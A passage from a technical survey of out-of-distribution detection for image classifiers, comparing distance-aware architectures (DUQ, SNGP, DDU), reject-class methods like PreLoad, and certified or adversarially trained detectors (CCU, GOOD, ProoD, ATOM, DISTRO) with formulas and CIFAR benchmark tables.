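Every method that measures distance between features is vulnerable to feature collapse, in which an unfamiliar input, such as a coffee stain, gets the same features as a familiar one, such as a cat. Training for accuracy rewards a network for discarding information that doesn't help tell the classes apart, but that information may be what makes an input unfamiliar.

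*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the conflict with an invented task. Each input has two numbers, both usually between about −2 and 2, and the label depends almost entirely on the sign of the first. An accurate classifier ignores the second number. Whether it should reject the input (1, 1000) depends on what the second number measures. A value of 1000 should raise an alarm if it is a patient's blood test result, but the classifier is right to ignore it if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The designer has to decide whether such inputs should be rejected, because the labelled data can't determine this.

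Their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), replaces softmax with one centre per class in feature space. The score for class *c* is

*K*_c = e^(−*d*_c / 2σ²)

where *d*_c is the mean squared difference between the centre and the input's features, after multiplication by a matrix learned for that class. With their setting of σ = 0.1, the score is 0.95 at *d* = 0.001, 0.37 at *d* = 0.02 and 0.007 at *d* = 0.1. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and a low highest score marks the input as unfamiliar.

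This is an RBF network on top of a deep one. To make it trainable, van Amersfoort and colleagues keep each centre at a running average of its class's features instead of learning it by gradient descent, and use a separate yes-or-no loss for each class. Against feature collapse they add a penalty:

λ × (‖gradient‖² − 1)²

The gradient measures how much the sum of the scores changes when the pixels change. A penalty only on large gradients would keep the output smooth, but a network that ignored its input would satisfy it. The two-sided penalty also applies when the gradient is too small, so it pushes the network to react to changes in the image. On a two-dimensional test problem, only the two-sided penalty confined high confidence to the area around the data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative because the penalty controls sensitivity in just one direction at each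 point. In theory, the features could still collapse in all the other directions.

| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy | AUROC on house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 94.1% | 90.6% |
| DUQ without the penalty | 94.2% | 86.1% |
| DUQ with the penalty | 93.2% | 92.7% |

Measuring distance to class centres detected unfamiliar inputs less well than softmax did until the penalty was added. The penalty then lowered accuracy by a point, as the invented task would suggest. On clothing images (Fashion-MNIST), with MNIST digits as the unfamiliar inputs, the penalty made little difference. The best setting raised AUROC from 94.8% to 95.5%, while the strongest lowered AUROC to 93.4% and reduced accuracy by half a point.

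The penalty also makes each training epoch take about five times as long as with softmax. DUQ has proved hard to scale up. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) describes attempts to train it with a larger network on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Training failed to produce a reasonable classifier until the experimenters replaced the gradient penalty with spectral normalisation, which limits the size of the weights directly.

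### A distance-aware output layer

Spectral normalisation, an older technique, is also part of a competing method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced. In a longer account, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), Liu, Padhy and colleagues prove that if the true labels could be anything where a classifier has no data, predicting equal probabilities minimises the worst-case loss for cross-entropy and similar loss functions. This also supports the uniform target. They note that the rule is cautious. A pickup truck is unfamiliar to a classifier trained on ordinary trucks, but "truck" is still a better guess than "frog".

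SNGP changes a standard network in two places. The first is the output layer, which becomes a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts both a value for each logit and a variance expressing how uncertain that value is. As an input's features move away from those of the training data, the predicted logits shrink towards zero and the variance rises to its maximum. The network then computes

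probabilities = softmax( logits / √(1 + (π/8) × variance) )

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the usual confidence of 93.6% when the variance is zero, and 70.2% when it is 10. If the logits also shrink to 1, 0.25 and 0, the confidence falls to 42.5%, not far above the minimum of 33.3% for three classes.

An exact Gaussian process would be too slow for large datasets, so SNGP approximates it with a layer of random cosine waves. Cosines repeat, and in a one-dimensional test the approximation fluctuated in regions away from the data, where the exact process was smooth. SNGP is therefore expected to have low confidence far from the data, but this is not strictly guaranteed.

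The second change preserves distances in the earlier layers. Each block of a residual network adds something to its input, so its output is *x* + *g*(*x*). If *g* can stretch the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most *c*, with *c* below 1, then the distance between the block's two outputs is between 1 − *c* and 1 + *c* times the distance between its inputs, so the block can't map different inputs to the same output. Spectral normalisation enforces this limit by measuring the most each weight matrix can stretch a vector and scaling the matrix down if that factor is above *c*.

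This protection weakens over many blocks. After ten blocks, the distance is between 0.35 and 2.6 times the original if *c* = 0.1, and between 0.001 and 58 times if *c* = 0.5. The proof also requires the features to have as many dimensions as the input, but image classifiers usually use fewer. Liu, Padhy and colleagues consider strictly preserving distances impossible in practice and probably undesirable, so they treat *c* as a setting to tune.

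They trained each network ten times. The detection figures are AUROC, using softmax confidence as the score.

| Ordinary data | Network | Accuracy | House numbers | The other CIFAR dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 95.8% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | New output layer only | 95.8% | 96.4% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SNGP | 95.7% | 96.0% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 80.4% | 79.9% | 79.5% |
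| CIFAR-100 | New output layer only | 80.3% | 83.5% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SNGP | 80.3% | 84.6% | 79.8% |

SNGP lost essentially no accuracy, including on ImageNet, where accuracy went from 76.2% to 76.1%, although Liu, Padhy and colleagues report no detection results for that dataset. Accuracy on corrupted images rose slightly, from 79.0% to 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 40.5% to 41.1% on ImageNet. Outlier exposure did much worse on corrupted images in experiments by Li and colleagues.

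Detection improved modestly, and very little on near-OOD inputs. Nearly all of the improvement on images came from the new output layer. This is surprising because the layer didn't work properly on two-dimensional toy problems without spectral normalisation. Both changes helped on text, where Liu, Padhy and colleagues trained a language model to sort chatbot requests into 150 services and tested it on requests that matched none of them. AUROC was 89.7% for the standard network, 92.2% with spectral normalisation, 94.1% with the new output layer and 96.9% with both, while accuracy stayed at about 96.5%.

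### Later methods of the same kind

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), from 2023, keeps the softmax and detects unfamiliar inputs in a separate step. According to *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty methods, DDU trains a residual network with spectral normalisation and then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. It treats an input as unfamiliar if its features have low density under these Gaussians, and as ambiguous if the softmax output is even. This would separate the two cases that a uniform target confuses, the common side of a euro coin and a poker chip. The coin's features would lie among those of other coins, although its country is unclear, and the chip's features should lie elsewhere.

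*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) removes DUQ's gradient penalty and replaces the underlying network with one whose construction limits how much it can shrink or stretch the distance between any two inputs. Training therefore no longer has to encourage these limits.

The older methods are still used for comparison. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) includes SNGP among its benchmarks, and the *probly* library offers DUQ with the σ of 0.1 and penalty weight of 0.5 used in the 2020 CIFAR-10 experiment. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) recommends such methods where speed is critical, since they need only one pass through one network. It also repeats an earlier warning that their reliability depends on the architecture and training choices.

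### Compared with training on noise

Barbu and Mou tested most of these designs on the same data, which makes the dependence easy to see. The table below gives their results, averaged over ten runs, and the original results for ACET and the ordinary network it started from. The last two columns show AUROC.

| Ordinary data | Network | Accuracy | The other CIFAR dataset | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
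| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 94.01% | 86.0% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | RBF output | 81.60% | 76.5% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | DUQ | 93.27% | 83.8% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SNGP | 93.65% | 88.5% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Compact support | 93.82% | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard, in the ACET study | 91.13% | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 91.56% | 85.2% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 73.82% | 75.0% | 78.1% |
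| CIFAR-100 | RBF output | 49.77% | 65.2% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | DUQ | 68.40% | 71.9% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | SNGP | 73.70% | 73.9% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Compact support | 75.54% | 76.2% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard, in the ACET study | 68.03% | 71.8% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 67.76% | 72.0% | 91.2% |

ACET is the least accurate of the competitive methods, but it is about as accurate as the network it started from. Barbu and Mou nonetheless conclude that it gives up accuracy for better detection.

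ACET improved detection of house numbers by 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100, far more than any of the architectures did, but it did not improve detection of near OOD inputs. On those inputs, SNGP and the compact-support network each gained a little over two points with CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-100, the compact-support network gained 1.2 points and SNGP lost 1.1. An architecture has no particular kind of negative example to adapt to, which may be why its effect is more even and may also make the result easier to reproduce. When Tang and colleagues retrained ACET in 2026, most of its advantage on house numbers disappeared, whereas SNGP made small gains on them in both studies described here.

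DUQ is less dependable. When trained on CIFAR-10, it improved detection of house numbers in both studies, but with CIFAR-100 it lost more than five points of accuracy and detected both kinds of unfamiliar image worse than a standard network. The RBF output layer did worst. Barbu and Mou suspect that its training got stuck, because its errors on the training data were also high.

The compact-support results look best on CIFAR-100, but they probably overstate the method's performance somewhat, because Barbu and Mou chose the shape parameter for each dataset using the test error and trained the network for longer than the standard one it was built on.

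### An extra class that outgrows the others

Rashid and colleagues keep the ordinary ReLU network and change only the reject class. In a standard network each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so all the logits grow at most in proportion to the distance. Their method, PreLoad, computes the logit of the reject class from the squares of the features instead, with weights that have to be positive:

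reject logit = *w*₁*h*₁² + *w*₂*h*₂² + … + *b*

Suppose a feature *h* grows with distance from the training data, the "cat" logit is 2*h*, and the reject logit is 0.1*h*². At *h* = 10 the logits are 20 and 10, so the network classifies the input as a cat with near certainty. At *h* = 20 they are equal, and at *h* = 30 they are 60 and 90, so the network rejects the input with near certainty. Rashid and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network the reject class eventually gets the highest probability along almost every ray. Like the theorem it responds to, the proof gives no distance at which this happens. For other networks, they prove only that the confidence in an ordinary class can't approach 1, so it could still be 99.99%.

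The squares control only how PreLoad behaves far from the training data, so it also trains its reject class on 300,000 web photographs to recognise realistic OOD images. This makes it a form of negative training too. Rashid and colleagues compared it with outlier exposure and a plain reject class, both trained on the same photographs, and with DDU, which uses no such photographs. The table gives the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary images. The distant inputs are uniform noise multiplied by 10,000, and two of the six standard test sets are noise within the normal range.

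| Ordinary data | Method | Accuracy | Distant noise | Six standard test sets | The other CIFAR dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 94.9% | 100.0% | 51.1% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | DDU | 94.9% | 0.0% | 38.0% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | OE | 95.5% | 100.0% | 11.7% | 33.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain reject class | 92.8% | 20.0% | 5.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | PreLoad | 93.5% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 27.3% |
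| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary training | 77.3% | 100.0% | 77.2% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | DDU | 77.3% | 0.0% | 66.0% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | OE | 77.1% | 100.0% | 60.2% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain reject class | 73.6% | 20.0% | 27.5% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | PreLoad | 71.9% | 0.0% | 25.9% | 80.5% |

Outlier exposure failed completely on distant noise, as one would expect from the theorem. The plain reject class accepted an average of 20% of the noise over five runs, with an error bar of 20 points, which is what results if four runs reject everything and one accepts everything. For networks trained on house numbers, the average was 80%. So a reject class can have the largest logit far from the data, as Vernekar and colleagues argued, but whether it does seems to depend on chance differences between training runs. Squaring the features removes this dependence.

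On realistic images, though, PreLoad and the plain reject class perform almost equally well, so the web photographs must account for most of the rejection there. DDU shows a similar split without using any negative examples. It rejected all the distant noise but accepted more images from the other CIFAR dataset than the ordinary network did. The comparison may be a little unfair to DDU, since Rashid and colleagues fitted its Gaussian clouds to an ordinary network, apparently without the spectral normalisation that the full method uses. Even so, an unseen animal isn't far from the training data in the theorem's sense, so a design that only controls confidence at great distances can't be expected to reject it.

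PreLoad lost 5.4 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100, more than any other method in the comparison. Adding it to an already trained network and fine-tuning for ten epochs reduced the loss to 0.5 points, and the network still rejected all the distant noise. But it accepted 39.5% of inputs from the six standard test sets, up from 25.9%.

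## Combining training and architecture to obtain guarantees

The theorem that Rashid and colleagues proved for PreLoad concerns inputs very far from the training data and does not cover slightly altered versions of a particular photograph. Negative training gives no guarantee for these either, as CEDA's failure close to its own noise images showed. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values, each with 256 possible levels. If every value can move by up to two levels, which is hardly visible, a single photograph has 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, variants. Training covers almost none of them, and adversarial examples exploit such small shifts.

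In *ATOM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the network accepted only 3.66% of unfamiliar ones. After an attack made small changes to the unfamiliar images to raise the network's confidence, the network accepted 99.94% of them.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that confidence stays below a stated bound throughout a region, so no attack within that region can push it higher. Surviving an attack doesn't prove this, since a better attack might succeed.

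To compare methods, researchers replace each OOD input's confidence with the highest confidence anywhere in its neighbourhood and then compute the AUROC. Finding that maximum exactly is infeasible for large networks, but an attack gives a lower bound on it and a certificate gives an upper bound. Using the upper bound gives the guaranteed AUROC, which is zero for a network without a certificate. Suppose two ordinary photographs have confidences of 0.99 and 0.80, and an unfamiliar one has 0.30. An attack raises the 0.30 to 0.85, and a certificate shows that no image in the neighbourhood exceeds 0.995. The usual AUROC is 100%, the attacked AUROC is 50% and the guaranteed AUROC is 0%, so the true worst case lies between 0% and 50%.

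### Adding density models to the classifier

The first certificates for neighbourhoods of OOD inputs came from Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*. Their method, certified certain uncertainty (CCU), trains two density models alongside the classifier, one for the real data and one for the negative examples. It combines all three:

probability of class *k* = ( *p*ᵢₙ(*x*)*s*ₖ(*x*) + λ*p*ₒᵤₜ(*x*)/*K* ) / ( *p*ᵢₙ(*x*) + λ*p*ₒᵤₜ(*x*) )

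Here *s*ₖ is the network's softmax probability, *p*ᵢₙ and *p*ₒᵤₜ are the two densities, and λ is the assumed ratio of negative to real inputs, which Meinke and Hein set to 1. The formula is the ideal output under the uniform target, *q*πₖ + (1 − *q*)/*K*, with each part replaced by an explicit estimate. CCU computes this blend for every input, whereas an ordinary network has to learn it from examples and can get it badly wrong on inputs unlike them. As before, blending doesn't change the predicted label.

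Each density is a weighted sum of 100 Gaussians:

*p*ᵢₙ(*x*) = Σⱼ αⱼ e^(−*d*(*x*, μⱼ)² / 2σⱼ²)

The outlier density has the same form, with weights βⱼ, centres νⱼ and widths θⱼ. The distance *d* accounts for how much the training images vary in each direction. Training keeps every outlier width at least twice the largest real-data width, so the real-data density falls faster with distance and the second part of the blend dominates.

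In an example with ten classes, there is one Gaussian of each kind, and the two have the same centre, equal weights and widths of 1 and 2. At a distance d from the centre, the ratio of their densities is e^(−0.375d²). Even if the softmax confidence were 100%, the combined confidence would be 47% at a distance of 1, 13% at 3 and 10.01% at 5.

The theorem on distant inputs turns this into a stated distance. Confidence is at most (1 + ε)/*K* if the nearest training example is at least this far away:

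*D*₁ + *D*₂(2/Δ + 1/√Δ) + θ√( (2/Δ) log( (*K* − 1)*A* / (ελβ) ) ), where Δ = θ²/σ² − 1

*D*₁ is the distance from that training example to the real-data centre closest to the input relative to the centre's width σ. *D*₂ is the distance from this centre to an outlier centre with width θ and weight β, and *A* is the sum of the real-data weights. The published formula omits the 2 under the root, although the steps of the proof produce it. In the example, *D*₁ and *D*₂ are zero, and the formula correctly gives a distance of 3.0 for a confidence of 13%.

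A second result bounds confidence throughout a ball of radius *R* around an input *x*₀:

confidence ≤ (1/*K*) × (1 + *Kb*/λ) / (1 + *b*/λ)

*b* = Σⱼ αⱼ e^(−max(*d*(*x*₀, μⱼ) − *R*, 0)² / 2σⱼ²) / Σⱼ βⱼ e^(−(*d*(*x*₀, νⱼ) + *R*)² / 2θⱼ²)

The ratio *b* is computed as if the input were *R* closer to every real-data centre and *R* further from every outlier centre. A single point can rarely be both, so the bound is conservative. In the example, the bound for an input at a distance of 5 is 12.6% for a ball of radius 1 and 85% for a ball of radius 2.

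Meinke and Hein tested CCU on 200 images of uniform noise. Around each image, they computed the largest ball in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 11% for CIFAR-10 and 1.1% for CIFAR-100, which is 1.1 times its lowest possible value. They then attacked several networks inside these balls. In this experiment, ACET started its searches from web photographs rather than noise. The last three columns show AUROC.

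| Ordinary data | Method | Accuracy | The other CIFAR dataset | House numbers | Attacked noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 94.4% | 87.3% | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | OE | 95.3% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 93.9% | 86.9% | 93.7% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CCU | 94.2% | 94.2% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary training | 76.7% | 78.6% | 78.8% | 0.1% |
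| CIFAR-100 | OE | 75.3% | 81.6% | 93.5% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 74.8% | 77.2% | 73.9% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CCU | 74.1% | 80.2% | 94.2% | 100.0% |

Outlier exposure detected unaltered uniform noise with an AUROC of about 99% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but failed completely on inputs near that noise. CCU's guaranteed AUROC is 94.7% on CIFAR-10 and 98.7% on CIFAR-100, assuming that every ball contains an input with the highest confidence its certificate allows. CCU was 2.6 points less accurate than ordinary training on CIFAR-100, although Meinke and Hein describe it as having no loss of accuracy.

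The ACET result depended on the starting points used in training. When Meinke and Hein trained it around uniform noise, its AUROC under attack fell to 35.9% on CIFAR-10 and 14.6% on CIFAR-100, even though the test attacks also started from uniform noise. During training, ACET searched a cube around each image, but the test attacks searched large ellipsoids that overlapped little with those cubes.

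Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) found in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* that the same mismatch of shapes makes CCU's certificates useless against small changes to individual pixels. If each colour value can change by up to 0.01, the possible images fill a cube, and CCU has to certify an ellipsoid that contains it, which is enormous in thousands of dimensions. Even for uniform noise, the resulting bound on confidence was higher than CCU's confidence on any ordinary test image. Gaussian mixtures are also too crude to separate one kind of photograph from another, so CCU gives no meaningful guarantee for near OOD inputs.

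### Passing intervals through the network

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein's method, guaranteed out-of-distribution detection (GOOD), bounds the network's output directly, without a density model. It uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each colour value with the range of values an attacker could give it and calculates the resulting range for every unit, layer by layer.

Suppose a ReLU unit computes 2*a* − 3*b*, where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. The sum is largest when *a* is at its top and *b* at its bottom, which gives 0.9, and smallest in the opposite case, which gives −0.1. The ReLU turns the negative end into zero, so the next layer receives the range from 0 to 0.9. At the last layer, this process yields an upper bound *u*ₖₗ on how far the logit of class *k* can exceed that of class *l*, and therefore

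confidence ≤ the largest value, over all classes *k*, of 1 / Σₗ e^(−*u*ₖₗ)

If no logit in a three-class network can exceed another by more than 0.5, confidence can't exceed 45%.

The ranges are always valid but often too wide, because the method treats each unit separately. If two units both output *a*, their difference is always zero, but their ranges allow a difference of up to 0.2. The excess width grows from layer to layer, which restricts GOOD to fairly shallow networks.

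GOOD trains the network to make the bounds small. For each negative example, the loss is log(1 + *u*²/2), where *u* is the largest of the bounds *u*ₖₗ. The logarithm matters because *u* can start out orders of magnitude larger than the loss on labelled images. A *u* of 100 gives a loss of only 8.5, and a *u* of 0.5 gives 0.12. Still, adding the full loss at once makes the network assign equal probabilities to all classes for every input and never recover, so training gradually increases the loss weight and the size of the neighbourhood.

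On CIFAR-10, the neighbourhood allowed each colour value to change by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. When GOOD applied the bound to every negative example, it lowered confidence on ordinary images too, because the web photographs used as negatives included some CIFAR-10 classes. GOOD₈₀ applies the bound only to the easiest 80% of the negative examples in each batch. For the rest, it uses only the images themselves, without their neighbourhoods.

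With CIFAR-100 images as the unfamiliar inputs, GOOD₈₀ had an AUROC of 85.6% and a guaranteed AUROC of 42.3%. The full version, GOOD₁₀₀, had a higher guarantee of 54.2%, but its AUROC on unaltered images was only 70.0%, compared with 84.3% for ordinary training. Outlier exposure did better than GOOD₈₀ on unaltered images, with an AUROC of 92.4%, but fell to 11.0% under attack, so GOOD₈₀ is provably better in the worst case.

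Certification is much easier when ordinary and negative data are more clearly separated. For a house-number classifier, GOOD₁₀₀ guaranteed an AUROC of at least 97.3% on all four test sets shown in the main results, even when each input value could change by up to 0.03. Its accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.5% for ordinary training.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein also report almost no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. GOOD₈₀ and ordinary training both reached 90.1%, but only because both used the same restricted architecture. A standard ResNet-18 reaches about 95%. The restricted architecture is less accurate mainly because interval bounds rule out better ones. On CIFAR-100, a later attempt to train GOOD with the same settings produced classifiers with accuracy below 25%.

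### A separate detector with a certificate

The authors of that later attempt, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid the restriction by certifying only a small detector. Their method, ProoD, joins it to an unrestricted classifier:

probability of class *k* = *q*(*x*)*s*ₖ(*x*) + (1 − *q*(*x*))/*K*

This is the CCU formula again, but the detector, a five-layer network, estimates *q* directly as the probability that an input is real data. A softmax probability can't exceed 1, so whatever the classifier does, the confidence in a neighbourhood is at most

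1/*K* + (1 − 1/*K*) × the largest *q* in the neighbourhood

If interval bounds show that *q* stays below 0.3, the confidence of a ten-class system stays below 37%. The proof bounds one number instead of one for every pair of classes, which makes training more stable and allows for many classes.

The detector trains first, using the ordinary loss on real images and the worst-case loss over the interval on outliers. A constant Δ is then added to its logit, which raises its estimate of the probability that an input is real. This protects detection of unaltered images but weakens the guarantee. With Δ = 3, the value used for CIFAR-10, a bound of 0.3 on *q* becomes 0.90, and the confidence bound rises from 37% to 91%. The classifier then trains with outlier exposure on the combined output while the detector's weights stay fixed.

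ProoD also has low confidence far from the data. The weights in the detector's last layer are all negative, and they multiply ReLU outputs, which can't be negative. If any of these outputs keeps growing along a ray, the detector's logit falls without limit, *q* approaches zero and the probability of every class approaches 1/*K*. The theorem excludes rays along which none of the outputs keeps growing. Meinke and colleagues searched 100 directions for such a ray and found none. Unlike CCU's theorem, this one doesn't specify how far from the data confidence becomes low.

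The table shows their comparison using 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers and changes of up to 0.01 per value. The AUROC columns use the other CIFAR dataset as the unfamiliar images. ATOM and ACET are published networks with a different architecture.

| Ordinary data | Method | Accuracy | Unaltered AUROC | Attacked AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 95.01% | 90.0% | 0.6% | 0% |
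| CIFAR-10 | OE | 95.53% | 96.1% | 6.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 95.20% | 93.7% | 14.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 91.48% | 91.2% | 80.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | GOOD₈₀ | 90.13% | 87.2% | 63.9% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ProoD | 95.47% | 96.0% | 43.9% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary training | 77.38% | 77.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | OE | 77.28% | 83.9% | 0.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 75.06% | 64.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
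| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 74.43% | 79.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ProoD | 76.79% | 80.5% | 23.2% | 23.1% |

ProoD matches GOOD₈₀'s guarantee on CIFAR-10 and is five points more accurate. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.59 points less accurate than ordinary training. With OpenImages, another photograph collection, as outliers, it was only 0.22 points less accurate than ordinary training on CIFAR-100 and 0.02 points less accurate on CIFAR-10.

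The certified detector doesn't cause these small losses. Meinke and colleagues also attached it to a classifier that had already been trained with outlier exposure, and accuracy could not change because the formula preserves the order of the classes. With OpenImages as outliers, the guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-100 images was 44.7%, compared with 46.1% when the classifier was trained on the combined output. A separate detector therefore avoids the accuracy loss of a shared network, although the classifier can still lose accuracy through its own outlier exposure.

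The detector would be of little use alone, because its AUROC for CIFAR-100 images was 67.4%, compared with 90.0% for an ordinary classifier's confidence. The combination works because the classifier assigns low confidence to unaltered outliers, and the detector limits the damage when an attack fools the classifier.

The method also works on larger images. On a version of ImageNet with nine types of animal, ProoD reached 97.25% accuracy, compared with 96.34% for ordinary training. Its guaranteed AUROC was 57.5% for flowers, 65.7% for cars and 67.4% for aircraft.

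These guarantees offer little protection at a typical threshold. When Meinke and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, an attacker could, under ProoD's certificate, still get up to 99.9% of CIFAR-100 images and all house-number images accepted. The attack they ran got 99.7% and 100% accepted, respectively. The guaranteed AUROC was only 46%, so a designer would have to reject a large share of ordinary images to benefit from the guarantee.

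### Hard outliers without a proof

ATOM makes outlier training more robust but does not try to certify that robustness. Chen and colleagues add a reject class to the network and, before every epoch, rank 400,000 random web photographs from lowest to highest reject probability. For CIFAR-10, they skip the first 50,000 and train on the next 100,000. For CIFAR-100, they skip the first 200,000. The skipped images are the ones the network rates most like ordinary data, and some probably do show a known class. An attack first alters the outliers in half of each batch to lower their reject probability.

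ATOM's reported results were averaged over six test sets, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, it accepted 1.7% of unaltered OOD images and 20.6% of attacked ones. On CIFAR-100, it accepted 32.3% of unaltered OOD images and 38.7% of attacked ones. ACET, the next best method under attack, accepted about three quarters of the attacked images on both datasets.

But ATOM was not robust to a stronger attack by Meinke and colleagues, which reduced its AUROC to 14.4% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on CIFAR-100. The attack changed each value by at most 0.01, about a third of the 8/255 that Chen and colleagues had trained their networks to withstand. Training had made the network's output so flat around outliers that the gradient was often exactly zero, which gives a simple gradient-based attack no direction to follow. To get around this, Meinke and colleagues started from several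 points, including a lower-contrast version of the image, and added an attack that needs no gradients.

Retraining gave inconsistent results. A retrained ATOM network for CIFAR-100 kept an AUROC of 50.3% under attack, but its accuracy was only 68.3%, nine points below ordinary training. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) nonetheless argues that certified methods can't yet compete with adversarially trained ones at a perturbation size of 8/255. Meinke and colleagues report the opposite for CIFAR-10, where ProoD's guarantees extended well to that size and their retrained ATOM and ACET networks were not robust. They describe ProoD's guarantees at that size as quite weak on CIFAR-100.

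ATOM's reject class is also oversensitive on ordinary images. In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) attacked CIFAR-10 images with changes of at most 2/255, which cut ATOM's accuracy from 92.3% to zero. They attribute the drop to the reject class, which any slight change to the image triggers.

### Certificates by averaging over noise

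Franco and colleagues propose a certificate that works with any architecture. It applies to a smoothed classifier, which averages the network's output over many copies of the input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Averaging limits how fast the output can change. If the smoothed confidence *p* is above one half, then at any distance below σΦ⁻¹(*p*) it is at most

*p* + √(2/π) Φ⁻¹(*p*)

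where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For *p* = 0.6, the bound is 80%. Above about 0.66 it exceeds 100% and says nothing. The program estimates *p* from 10,000 noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

Franco and colleagues' full method, DISTRO, adds a denoiser in front of ProoD's classifier and keeps its certified detector. Accuracy stayed at 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and 76.8% on CIFAR-100, and average AUROC on unaltered images stayed at 98.7% and 90.9%. AUROC under attack rose from 64.2% to 83.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.8% to 62.8% on CIFAR-100. When they retrained both methods with the same architecture and outliers, these gains shrank to seven points on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100. The denoiser adds random noise, which also makes standard attacks less effective.

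For small changes to each pixel, DISTRO's guarantee is practically the same as ProoD's. The smoothing certificate appears stronger, but its guaranteed AUROCs of 89.0% on CIFAR-10 and 59.4% on CIFAR-100 are hard to accept as guarantees, because Franco and colleagues give a score of zero to any input with *p* at or below one half, where their theorem doesn't apply. An OOD input without a certificate therefore counts as if the method had proved its confidence to be zero. More recent work on smoothing includes *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026).

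### The approaches side by side

The table below compares the approaches on CIFAR-10. Each arrow goes from the result of ordinary training to the method's result in the same study, since baselines differ between studies. Near-OOD inputs are CIFAR-100 images, and the worst case allows each value in those images to change by up to 0.01. The near-OOD and accuracy figures come from Hein and colleagues for ACET, here trained on noise; Liu, Padhy and colleagues for SNGP, the distance-aware architecture; Rashid and colleagues for PreLoad; and Meinke and Hein for CCU. The distant-noise result for outlier exposure also comes from Rashid and colleagues. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured GOOD₈₀ and CCU's worst case, and the remaining figures come from Meinke and colleagues.

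| Approach | Distant inputs | Near OOD, AUROC | Worst case, AUROC | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training (ACET) | Confident far enough away | 85.6% → 85.2% | No comparable measurement | 91.1% → 91.6% |
| Outlier exposure | Accepts all distant noise | 90.0% → 96.1% | 6.0% attacked, no guarantee | 95.0% → 95.5% |
| Architecture alone (SNGP) | Low confidence expected, no proof | 89.3% → 90.2% | No comparable measurement | 95.8% → 95.7% |
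| Outliers and squared features (PreLoad) | Proof of rejection, no stated distance | No comparable measurement | No comparable measurement | 94.9% → 93.5% |
| Outliers and density models (CCU) | Proof with a stated distance | 87.3% → 94.2% | 23.3% attacked, no useful guarantee | 94.4% → 94.2% |
| Outliers and interval bounds (GOOD₈₀) | Low confidence in tests, no proof | 84.3% → 85.6% | 42.3% guaranteed | 90.1% → 90.1% |
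| Mined and attacked outliers (ATOM) | No comparable measurement | 93.7%, no matching baseline | 14.4% attacked, no guarantee | 95.2%, no matching baseline |
| Outliers and a certified detector (ProoD) | Proof of low confidence, no stated distance | 90.0% → 96.0% | 41.9% guaranteed | 95.0% → 95.5% |

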